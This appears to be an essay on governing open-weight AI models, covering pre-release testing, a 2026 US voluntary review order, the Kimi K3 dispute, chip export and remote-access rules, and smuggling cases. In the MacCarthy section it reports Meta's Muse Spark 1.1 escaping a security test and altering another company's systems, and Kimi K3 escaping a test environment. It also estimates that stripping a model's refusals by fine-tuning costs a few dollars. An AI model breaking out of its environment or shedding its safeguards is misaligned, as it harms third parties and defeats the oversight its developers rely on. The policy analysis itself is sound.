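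Staged access is the most informative of these because the developer learns from how people use the model during the delay. Casper and colleagues explain that partial access lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or release plan before the full release. But users of a hosted model normally cannot alter its weights, as attackers will after release. A developer could partly address this by offering fine-tuning as a service during the trial. Toh and Jain note that a provider can detect hostile fine-tuning through such a service and cut off the customer, so the developer could study real attempts without giving anyone the weights.

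The stages also need enough time. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, found in 2024 that staged releases vary in length, and it quotes a comment that substantial research on social effects takes "multiple weeks, months, and some times years". Open-weight models have recently matched hosted models' hacking ability within four to seven months, so a competitor may publish an equivalent model before a cautious developer finishes its own trial.

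Developers sometimes rely on a licence instead, publishing the weights with a list of forbidden uses. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. A licence may influence a company that fears a lawsuit, but it does not make a model that failed its test safe to release.

Özcan and colleagues would allow open release only when credible evidence shows that the developer can mitigate the risks. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which seems right for an irreversible decision. Taken literally, however, this standard could block the open release of every highly capable model, since no test can prove safety. A workable rule would have to specify how much help to which adversaries is too much, and it would need a tester with no stake in the result. Özcan and colleagues observe that Meta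 released its most advanced open-weight series without publishing any assessment against its own safety framework.

### Why the United States did not restrict weights in 2024

The US government considered restricting open weights two years before the present dispute. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* sets out three approaches to "dual-use" models, which are powerful and have both peaceful and dangerous uses.

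The US government could restrict the weights by prohibiting wide distribution, controlling exports, licensing the firms that receive them or requiring a staged release. This might keep some dangerous tools from criminals and rival states. But it would hinder research on how models work, and could push investment and talent into more permissive countries. If those countries kept publishing comparable models, the risk would persist whatever the US did. Some respondents to NTIA's consultation argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights as speech, as some courts have held for software code. American courts have not settled this, so a mandatory test that could end in a ban on publication would probably face a constitutional challenge.

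A second approach was to monitor the most capable models and build the government's ability to respond if the danger grew. This was more precise, but it would cost public money and require companies to report. A third was to leave the market alone or actively promote openness, which would burden developers least but give officials the least information about the risks.

NTIA recommended monitoring and advised against restricting weights at that time. It also wanted the government to set criteria for which models should be tested before their weights became widely available, and to publish the test results as far as possible. NTIA based its advice against restrictions on the evidence in 2024, when open-weight developers had taken more than a year to match GPT-4. The same reasoning could lead to a different decision once the lag is a few months and an open-weight model can build working attacks.

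### The federal testing programme

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that created a voluntary federal test. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that developers may submit their most powerful models for up to 30 days before public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order rules out using this programme to require a licence or approval to publish a model, so any compulsory test would have to come from Congress.

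The National Security Agency (NSA), in consultation with other officials, sets the threshold for review using a classified benchmark of hacking ability, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* quotes David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI, as saying that officials had agreed to cover only models with a meaningful jump in hacking ability, such as Anthropic's Mythos, and not incremental versions of existing models. If officials apply the order this way, a developer could surpass Mythos's hacking ability through several modest updates without a review.

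The programme adds to existing agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic had let CAISI test their models since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had later made similar agreements, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the framework for these reviews. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that it had not disclosed the document, the measures testers would use or when companies would start using the framework. On 5 August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cited three unnamed people who knew the policy as saying that the framework did not cover open-weight models. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according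 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

If the report is correct, the programme tests hosted models, whose developers can still correct a mistake after release, but not open-weight models, whose developers cannot. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open-weight models did not yet match the best American hosted ones, so testing hosted models for new capabilities would normally alert the government to each capability before an open-weight model acquired it. But the first hosted model with a dangerous ability may be available only to approved customers, as Mythos was, in which case a later open release would give the ability to everyone else. Testing a hosted model also does not show how easily people could remove the safeguards of a different, downloadable one.

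Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot check how it defines an open-weight model, or whether a company could avoid a review by promising to publish its weights later. The programme reportedly focuses on hacking, so it may not review biological risks even in hosted models, although defenders need the most time for those.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 drew public attention to the argument. American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models, partly because of the accusations of distillation. Twenty-five companies and organisations replied on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

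The signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models. In their view, open models let many teams look for weaknesses and repair them, while reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. They asked the government to fund computing and shared evaluation tools and to avoid premature restrictions.

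The signatories also favoured protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This is sensible for a product that the maker can recall, but with a downloadable model the law would respond after the harm, when the file was already in circulation. Their concession about control is a reason to test for some harms before release.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied within days. He denied that his company had ever asked for a ban on open-weight models, and thought that banning their use by American businesses would do nothing to stop criminals, who are unlikely to run legitimate American businesses. He called instead for mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or hosted, for risks in hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model reliably acts as its developer intends). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.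 He wanted tests, rather than assumptions, to determine whether open weights increase the risk and whether developers can reduce it.

This is a stronger position than either a ban or an exemption, but Amodei did not specify the hardest part, which is what should happen to a model that failed and whether the testers would tamper with it first. If they tested only the model as shipped, an open-weight model with good refusals would pass too easily. If they removed the refusals of open-weight models but not those of hosted models, the open models would fail far more often. That result would reflect a real difference in risk, but it would also in effect restrict open release, which Anthropic says it doesn't want.

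In August, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) addressed the reported exemption. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agreed with the letter that a ban would be a terrible idea, but thought the letter's supporters had gone too far if they also opposed any review. His best example is Meta, whose hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test because of an outside tester's error and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting version 1.2 from the tests that version 1.1 should undergo just because people will be able to download the newer model.

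The example concerns accidents, where his case is strong. Most people who download a model don't want to misuse it, and many will run it with few changes from the version the developer tested. If that version tends to go beyond its assigned task and get into other people's computers, testing it before release can reveal this. According to MacCarthy, security researchers found that Kimi K3 had also escaped from a test environment, though it did not enter anyone else's systems.

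His answer on misuse is weaker. To the objection that testing is pointless when people can strip out the safeguards, he replies that people can also undo the safeguards of hosted models, through fine-tuning or distillation. But the provider of a hosted model can see such fine-tuning and stop it. The better reply is that the objection applies only to tests of the model as shipped. If testers strip out the safeguards themselves, they can report how easy it was as part of the result.

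### Commercial interests

Nearly everyone in this dispute would gain financially from winning it. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, so it benefits when thousands of companies run their own. Microsoft and Dell also sell computing. Meta and Mistral publish models, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that want cheap models.

Unlike MacCarthy, Anthropic sells access to hosted models and competes with free alternatives. In June, OpenAI, which publishes some models but earns most of its money from hosted ones, also called for mandatory federal testing. The Decoder pointed out that such testing would favour large, well-funded companies and could exclude Chinese open-weight models from the American market.

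These interests are a reason to check the claims rather than dismiss them. Commercial interests can also favor testing. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* warns that a single misuse could end openness altogether. If so, companies that depend on open weights have a commercial reason to want a credible test, because one reckless competitor could make them all lose their freedom to publish.

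### Whether openness helps defenders more

The signatories' claim about defenders is partly right. UK AISI says open-weight systems increase transparency and let many more people probe models for faults. A defender who needs to work on private data, or to study what an attacker's model can do, may have no good substitute for an open-weight model, as Hugging Face found after the attack on its servers.

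An open release doesn't necessarily help defenders more than attackers, since both receive the model on the same day. According to Zhang, an attacker in computer security needs only one successful exploit, while a defender has to guard every way in. Defenders also cannot yet trust AI tools enough to use them freely in the systems that attackers most want to enter. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards the view that attackers have the advantage, at least in the short term. A poll is weak evidence, but the signatories offered no measurements to support the opposite view.

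The clearest measured benefit to defenders came from restricted access. The companies in Anthropic's Project Glasswing disclosed many more software flaws after they received Mythos Preview, while most attackers did not have it. This supports the signatories' point that defenders need strong models, but it favours giving defenders the model first. Staged access would do this without ruling out a later open release. The developer would have to include small organisations and independent researchers among the early users, or the head start would go mainly to large companies that already defend themselves well.

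The claim that broad access favours defenders looks even weaker in biology, where defences such as vaccines take years to make and distribute, and Amodei doubts it. Nobody has directly measured whether broad access helps attackers or defenders more. This uncertainty is a reason for caution with biological capabilities, because a developer cannot withdraw weights after publishing them but can publish them later if the fear proves exaggerated.

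*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. The paper treats release tests as an initial filter against the most foreseeable harms, useful only together with other measures. That is a fair description of what a test can do, and a reason to keep the threshold for requiring one high enough that the many ordinary open-weight models never have to be tested.

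### Developers in other countries

The main obstacle to a release test is that a national law binds only the developers within its jurisdiction. If American law had required a test in July 2026, Moonshot could still have posted Kimi K3 from China without one. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for open release, so one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous.

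The effect on the time gained is easy to state. Suppose that a failed test delays one developer's release by *d* months, and that a developer outside the law would publish an equal model after *r* months. The public gains

time gained = min(*d*, *r*)

If a national test delays a model's release by six months but a foreign laboratory publishes an equivalent after two, the test delays public access to that capability by only two months rather than the full six. A national test therefore achieves most when the country's own open-weight developers are well ahead of foreign ones. In 2026 the most capable open-weight models came largely from China, so an American test would often have delayed a model for which people already had a substitute.

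Pre-release testing would still have some uses. It would cover American open releases such as gpt-oss and Meta's planned Muse Spark 1.2. A government that regularly tests models also becomes better at assessing foreign ones. CAISI examined GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 after their release. It could not stop anyone from downloading them, but it could tell defenders which attacks to expect.

MacCarthy wants to require foreign developers to meet US safety requirements before their models can be sold or hosted in the United States. A Chinese laboratory that wants American customers might accept a test as a condition. One that only posts its weights for anyone to download would lose less by refusing, and the government would then have to act against the repositories and cloud companies that supply the model.

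### China's position and the talks with Washington

China regulates some aspects of AI heavily, but its rules were not designed around this risk. Özcan and colleagues explain that its 2023 measures on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. The measures deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with dangerous capabilities that may appear in the most advanced models. A Chinese developer can therefore face close scrutiny of what its chatbot says to the public about politics without having to show what its published weights could help a hacker do.

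Thinking in China shows signs of changing. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, a national standards committee, recommends that developers and open-source communities work more closely on disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and clarifying security duties. Their own framework recommends tighter limits for open weights, and Z.AI applied a similar idea by giving GLM-5.3 to security partners before publishing it. None of this legally requires a model to pass a test before release. The framework is voluntary and reflects what one Chinese company and a Beijing-based research organisation consider reasonable. The government might impose something different on a successful export.

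Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it is also in China's interest. American and Chinese police already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scam centres, and MacCarthy thinks joint work on AI could survive the two countries' other quarrels if it stayed narrow and technical.

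Formal talks were due to begin in September 2026. Late that month, Axios reported that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on the most advanced AI. They are still far from agreeing on a common test, and two features of the American programme would make agreement harder. The benchmark that decides which models need a review is classified, so American officials could hardly share it with Chinese testers. The programme also exempts models with open weights. China's leading laboratories publish most of their best models, so Washington would be asking Beijing to test a kind of release that the United States doesn't test at home. MacCarthy argues that the exemption gives away a bargaining chip before the negotiation starts.

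A narrow agreement between two governments on biology looks the most achievable. Each could test its own developers' models for a short list of biological abilities before release and tell the other whether a model had passed, without sharing the weights or the test questions. Each would have to trust the other's result until the model was released, when it could run its own tests. Open weights make this check much easier than it would be for a hosted model, but it would come too late to prevent the release if the reported result was false.

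## Controlling chips and cloud computing

A government cannot order a foreign laboratory to test its models, but it may be able to limit the chips the laboratory uses to train them. Chips are easier to control than model files because they are physical objects that nobody can copy and share online. Few companies can make the most advanced chips. Nvidia, the leading supplier, relies on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, for the H200, so a rule that binds a handful of companies covers much of the world's supply. A large training run also takes thousands of chips, and a building with that many is hard to hide.

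American export law applies to these chips even when a Taiwanese factory makes them for a buyer in a third country. The October 2023 version of the rules requires a licence to ship them anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023).

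The United States has also tried to control model files. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models but not open-weight ones. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and in November 2026 it formally repealed the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), but the controls on chips remain.

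### Computing needs for training, modifying and running a model

A limit on chips affects people very differently depending on what they want to do with a model. The estimates below assume that one H100, a common Nvidia data-centre chip, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is about 40% of its theoretical peak, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. DeepSeek's published figures for training its V3 model imply a rate of about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ on a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, so the estimates may slightly overstate what the chips can do.

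Take 750 of these chips, which is roughly the limit in the American rule of November 2026. For a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, they would need

10²⁵ / (750 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 13 months. Now suppose that someone already has an open-weight model with 70 billion weights and wants to fine-tune it on 10 million tokens, perhaps to remove its refusals. This takes

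6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

which one chip could perform in about three hours. Eight chips would finish in just over 20 minutes. The training run takes more than two million times as much computation.

Running a model depends first on memory, because the chips have to hold all the weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. Developers can store weights with varying precision, and at 4 bits each, with 8 bits to a byte, the file takes up

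2.8 × 10¹² × 4 / 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes

or 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least 18 chips. The conversations need memory as well, and because servers commonly contain eight chips, a user would probably rent three servers with 24 chips in all.

Rental prices vary a good deal. The table assumes $3 per chip per hour.

| Task | Chips and time | Cost at $3 per chip-hour |
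|---|---|---|
| Train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP | 750 chips for about 13 months | About $21 million |
| Fine-tune a 70-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens | About 3 chip-hours | About $9 |
| Run a 2.8-trillion-weight model at 4 bits per weight | At least 18 chips for as long as needed | $54 an hour, or about $1,300 a day |

The training cost covers only the final run. Limits on chips could seriously hinder a developer training a new model, but could do little to stop someone modifying an existing one. A limit strict enough to prevent three chip-hours of fine-tuning would also stop most university research. Modifying the largest models falls in between, because few people own 18 data-centre chips, but a criminal group could rent them for an evening for a few hundred dollars.

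### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Export controls originally covered chip sales and did not settle whether a Chinese company could rent chips in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips while data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. About a year after BIS stopped enforcing its January 2025 framework, the Commerce Department said it would require licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. But according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, this guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

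BIS addressed the renting of chips in an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule applies while the agency is still collecting comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. The rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It therefore targets rival developers, and any effect on misuse by criminals would be indirect.

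The rule measures chips by total processing performance, or TPP. To calculate it, BIS takes the number of operations a chip can perform in a second at its theoretical peak, in trillions, and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP

An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate to companies from the restricted countries. In H100s, that is

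12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

Because the limit is on total performance, it takes fewer newer chips to reach it. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s, or 223 B300s, exceed it. A limit on the number of chips would allow more computing power as chips improved. But TPP ignores memory, which mainly determines how many chips a large model needs. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but considerably more memory. Even with H100s, a data centre could run 42 copies of Kimi K3 for Chinese customers while staying below the limit.

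The limit applies to all of a data centre's restricted customers together, so ten Chinese companies that each rented 80 H100s from the same operator would exceed it. Restricted customers are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the rule also covers a customer from elsewhere that trains or supplies models for such a company. A Chinese developer therefore cannot avoid the limit simply by hiring a firm in Singapore to do the training.

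The rule counts "linked data centers", which share work over a network, as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing chips among sites that work together. This suits large training runs, because their chips usually have to exchange results constantly. The rule is less effective against work that divides into independent jobs. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators and use them to fine-tune models, run experiments or answer customers' questions.

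Epoch AI's estimates suggest that a developer with 750 H100s would need about 53 years to match the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch speculatively puts at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Matching the compute of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 would take seven and a half months, and that of the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 would take five. The limit would therefore block the largest training runs at a single data centre, but a patient developer could still train a model that was among the best open-weight ones a year earlier.

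### Licences, exceptions and the 90-day period

A second part of the rule requires a licence to ship any quantity of the covered chips, for any use, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report.

Data centres that already provided significant computing to restricted companies before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions". Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not explained how it will decide individual applications, or what happens to an operator that applies but has no licence when the period ends. An operator denied future chips could still run the ones it has, so this penalty would work slowly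 unless BIS added others.

The rule exempts data centres that provide restricted companies with computing only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption spares ordinary business, but the same chips can usually also train language models, so the supplier would have to find out what its customer's customer was using them for.

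The rule also has a large geographic gap. National Law Review concludes that it does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips there have not been exported. A Chinese company that can no longer rent chips in Malaysia might try to rent them in Texas. An American operator could refuse or report the company, but the rule would not require it to do either.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, since the provider sends the customer no hardware or software. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over cloud computing. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill, but it has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI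 Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule. BIS has clearer authority over the sale of a chip than over how its owner later rents it out, and a court might uphold the controls on sales but reject those on rentals.

The rule also harms lawful businesses. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the same chips. Other companies may find it harder to make up lost revenue. The rule also tightens the conditions for factories to make advanced chips for outside designers, to stop Chinese companies from having foreign factories produce powerful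 chips they design. Holland & Knight note that designers in Israel cannot qualify for one of the two approved categories and face immediate disruption unless they are already in the other.

### Checking cloud customers

Customer checks, similar to the identity checks banks run on new clients, are the main way to enforce a limit on renting chips. A cloud company can ask who the customer is, who owns it, how it pays and what it plans to do, then compare the answers with how many chips the customer rents and for how long. The company doesn't need to read the customer's data to see that the customer has used 5,000 chips continuously for two months.

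The November rule requires a chip seller to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of them. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, and the seller needs a licence to proceed unless it resolves the doubt. The duty continues after the sale. WilmerHale explain that it applies to anyone who possesses the hardware, even an operator that had no part in importing it, so an operator that later begins to serve restricted companies above the limit needs its own licence.

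This gives sellers a strong reason to ask questions, but the companies answering may want to hide something. A customer can set up a company in a neutral country under a local owner, rent through a reseller, or divide its work among operators that do not compare records. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions. The article also reports that Malaysia's trade minister announced a requirement for data centres to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

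Electricity use is a useful check because it is hard to fake, but it works best for very large sites. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 750 of them use about half a megawatt, excluding cooling and other server components. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to scrutinise data centres above 10 megawatts. A site could exceed the new limit while staying far below that level.

These checks are mostly irrelevant to someone who wants to misuse a copied model. The November rule applies according to a company's nationality, so it would not cover a criminal group in France that rented 18 chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader duty for American cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report large training runs. These identity checks could help the police trace a criminal afterwards, but a cloud company could not easily identify the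 criminal in advance, because three chip-hours of fine-tuning look much the same whether the customer is removing a model's refusals or teaching it Welsh.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed investigation

Companies can also obtain restricted chips by having someone buy them legally in one country and smuggle them into another. There are no reliable statistics on this smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a central estimate of about 140,000. Even the lowest figure is 13 times the number of H100s that a data centre may now rent to Chinese companies without triggering the licence requirement.

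American prosecutors have brought more cases since then. Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024* reports that in November 2026 the Justice and Commerce Departments counted 17 defendants in six investigations, which together concerned billions of dollars' worth of chips. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* describes the arrest of a Californian accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth, or about 10,000 chips if each cost $30,000. These cases show that the authorities catch some smugglers, but not what share of the smuggling they stop.

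The largest publicly known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities suspect of diverting some of its Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed emerged in 2023 from 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, and bought roughly $2 billion worth of the chips, according to Shilov in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

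An inspection in September 2024 illustrates how hard such a case is to prove. Tayyar's *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, which relays an investigation by The New York Times, says that an American official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes. Officials worried that somebody might ship the boxes elsewhere after the inspection and suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but they had no conclusive evidence. Counting the chips in a building on one day gives inspectors little information about where the chips will be a month later.

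Later events suggest that a seller's own precautions can fail too. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and questioned its chief executive, Alice Huang. Yet a Malaysian subsidiary reportedly kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months, either from third parties or from Nvidia itself. Nvidia has argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission. By November 2026 the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, who is not related to him. Asianet Newsable's *US Launches Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Exports* reports that Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said it had not investigated Alice Huang for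 espionage.

The case partly concerns moving restricted chips into China without a licence, which was illegal throughout. But Megaspeed also rented computing power in Malaysian and Indonesian data centres to Chinese customers, which many companies thought was lawful. BIS now says its 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it has told companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Companies that relied on BIS's earlier advice about cloud computing will probably contest that interpretation.

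### Verifying where a chip is

If a chip could prove its location, an inspector would not have to find it in a warehouse. One method uses the time that signals take to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and each message has to go there and back, so

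maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of it. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer, however good its connection. Response time is useful in a test for smuggling because network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer.

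The method depends on keeping the key secret, because someone who extracted it could put it in another device in a permitted country and have that device answer instead. An owner could also disconnect the chip, so there would need to be consequences for a missing reply, such as an inspection or the loss of technical support. But honest operators also disconnect chips for repair or storage. Buyers may fear that a manufacturer able to locate their chips could also disable them, which would give them a reason to prefer a competitor's. The millions of chips already in use may also lack the necessary features.

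The November rule relies on customer records rather than signals from chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require exporters to equip controlled chips with location verification. If Megaspeed's chips had included this feature, officials could have checked whether they stayed in Malaysia, but not who was renting those that did. Location verification covers the movement of chips and customer checks cover their rental, so a government that adopted only one would push some of the traffic towards the route it left unchecked.

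### The licensed sale of H200s

The United States relaxed some controls while tightening others. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of licence applications to export certain chips to China, which BIS had previously presumed it would refuse. The most important of these chips was the H200, which is two generations behind Nvidia's best.

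The licences allowed Nvidia to ship to China and Macau at most half as many of these chips as it sold for use in the United States, and required an independent US laboratory to test them, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The text in the Federal Register (2026) also required the buyer to screen its own users to prevent unauthorised remote access. BIS would struggle to check this screening, because it depends on what a Chinese company does in its own data centre.

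China's government restricted the H200 trade more than the American conditions did. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Beijing allowed the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the American allowance was up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

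Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. Beijing wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. Republic World reports that Beijing restricted H200 imports even though those companies faced growing demand for computing.

This makes the effect of American controls harder to measure. The Chinese government was keeping out the chips waiting in Hong Kong, which were equivalent to 800 data centres at the limit of the November rule. If a Chinese laboratory ran short of computing in late 2026, its own government had caused some of that shortage.

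### Whether the controls have affected Chinese models

Chinese developers have said they lack chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computation. Developers might exaggerate a shortage to excuse a weaker model or win government support, but DeepSeek's explanation for V3.2's weakness is specific and technically plausible. Smugglers would also be unlikely to risk prison to supply chips if there were no need for them.

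Other evidence suggests that a chip shortage does less damage than expected. In *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), Gupta, Walker and Reddie studied Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model and argued that Chinese laboratories had used more efficient methods to get good results from chips that the US still allowed Nvidia to sell them. Epoch AI's comparison of R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at least partly supports this, though R1 may owe some of its efficiency to distillation.

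Neither kind of evidence shows how good Chinese models would have been without the controls. A Chinese laboratory that took four months to match an American model might have taken two without them, or might still have taken four because it lacked good data or staff. A simple comparison of models before and after the controls would reveal little, because the controls changed so often between 2022 and 2026 and so many chips were smuggled or rented.

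Losing chips would probably affect a developer less during the final training run than in the months before it, when researchers try many ideas to find the few that work, and after it, when the same chips have to serve customers. A developer with 7,500 H100s could complete a run the size of Kimi K2.5's in about 22 days. With half the chips, the run would take 45 days, a delay of about three weeks. But the developer could also test only roughly half as many ideas at a given size, which could slow it down for years without delaying any single model by much.

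Chip controls could help slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, because the developers they restrict include those that publish the strongest open-weight models. Even a modest slowdown could give defenders everywhere more time before the next capability becomes available for download. The measured lag in hacking is only four to seven months, so an extra two months would be a large gain. But nobody has shown that the controls produce a gain that large, and they do nothing about models already in circulation.

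These controls may also become less effective as China makes more of its own chips. James reports that Chinese chips had already taken much of the market that Nvidia hoped to win back with the H200. American controls and Beijing's import restrictions probably both helped create demand for Chinese chips. BIS can still slow Chinese chip makers by restricting their access to foreign factories and equipment, but it cannot set conditions on who rents a chip that a Chinese company designed, made and installed in China.

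## Acting on repositories, cloud hosts and payment firms

People who want to use a model that is already in circulation still need a copy of the file and hardware to run it on. Most of them rely on companies for the file, the hardware or both, and a government can give those companies orders.

A government can restrict access to a hosted model with one order to one company. According to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter on 12 June 2026 that required export licences before any foreign person could use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter cut off most of the world until 1 July, when access to Fable 5 returned with extra safeguards. To restrict Kimi K3 in the same way, a government would have to write to every company that distributes or runs the model, and some of those companies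 are in China.

### The channels and what each can do

| Channel | What its operator could do | Law that applies | Current practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories, such as Hugging Face and ModelScope | Check who downloads a model, remove it, ban the uploader | The EU requires hosts to act on notices of illegal content; US federal law sets no general duty to screen models | Hugging Face has content rules and a reporting tool, and seems to act mostly after complaints |
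| Mirrors and file-sharing networks | A mirror's owner can delete its copy; a file-sharing network has nobody who can delete them all | Courts in some countries can order internet providers to block a site | Blocking is mainly a copyright measure |
| Cloud companies that run models for customers | Refuse to offer a model, filter its answers, close or report an account | US export rules for some foreign customers | Each company chooses which models it offers |
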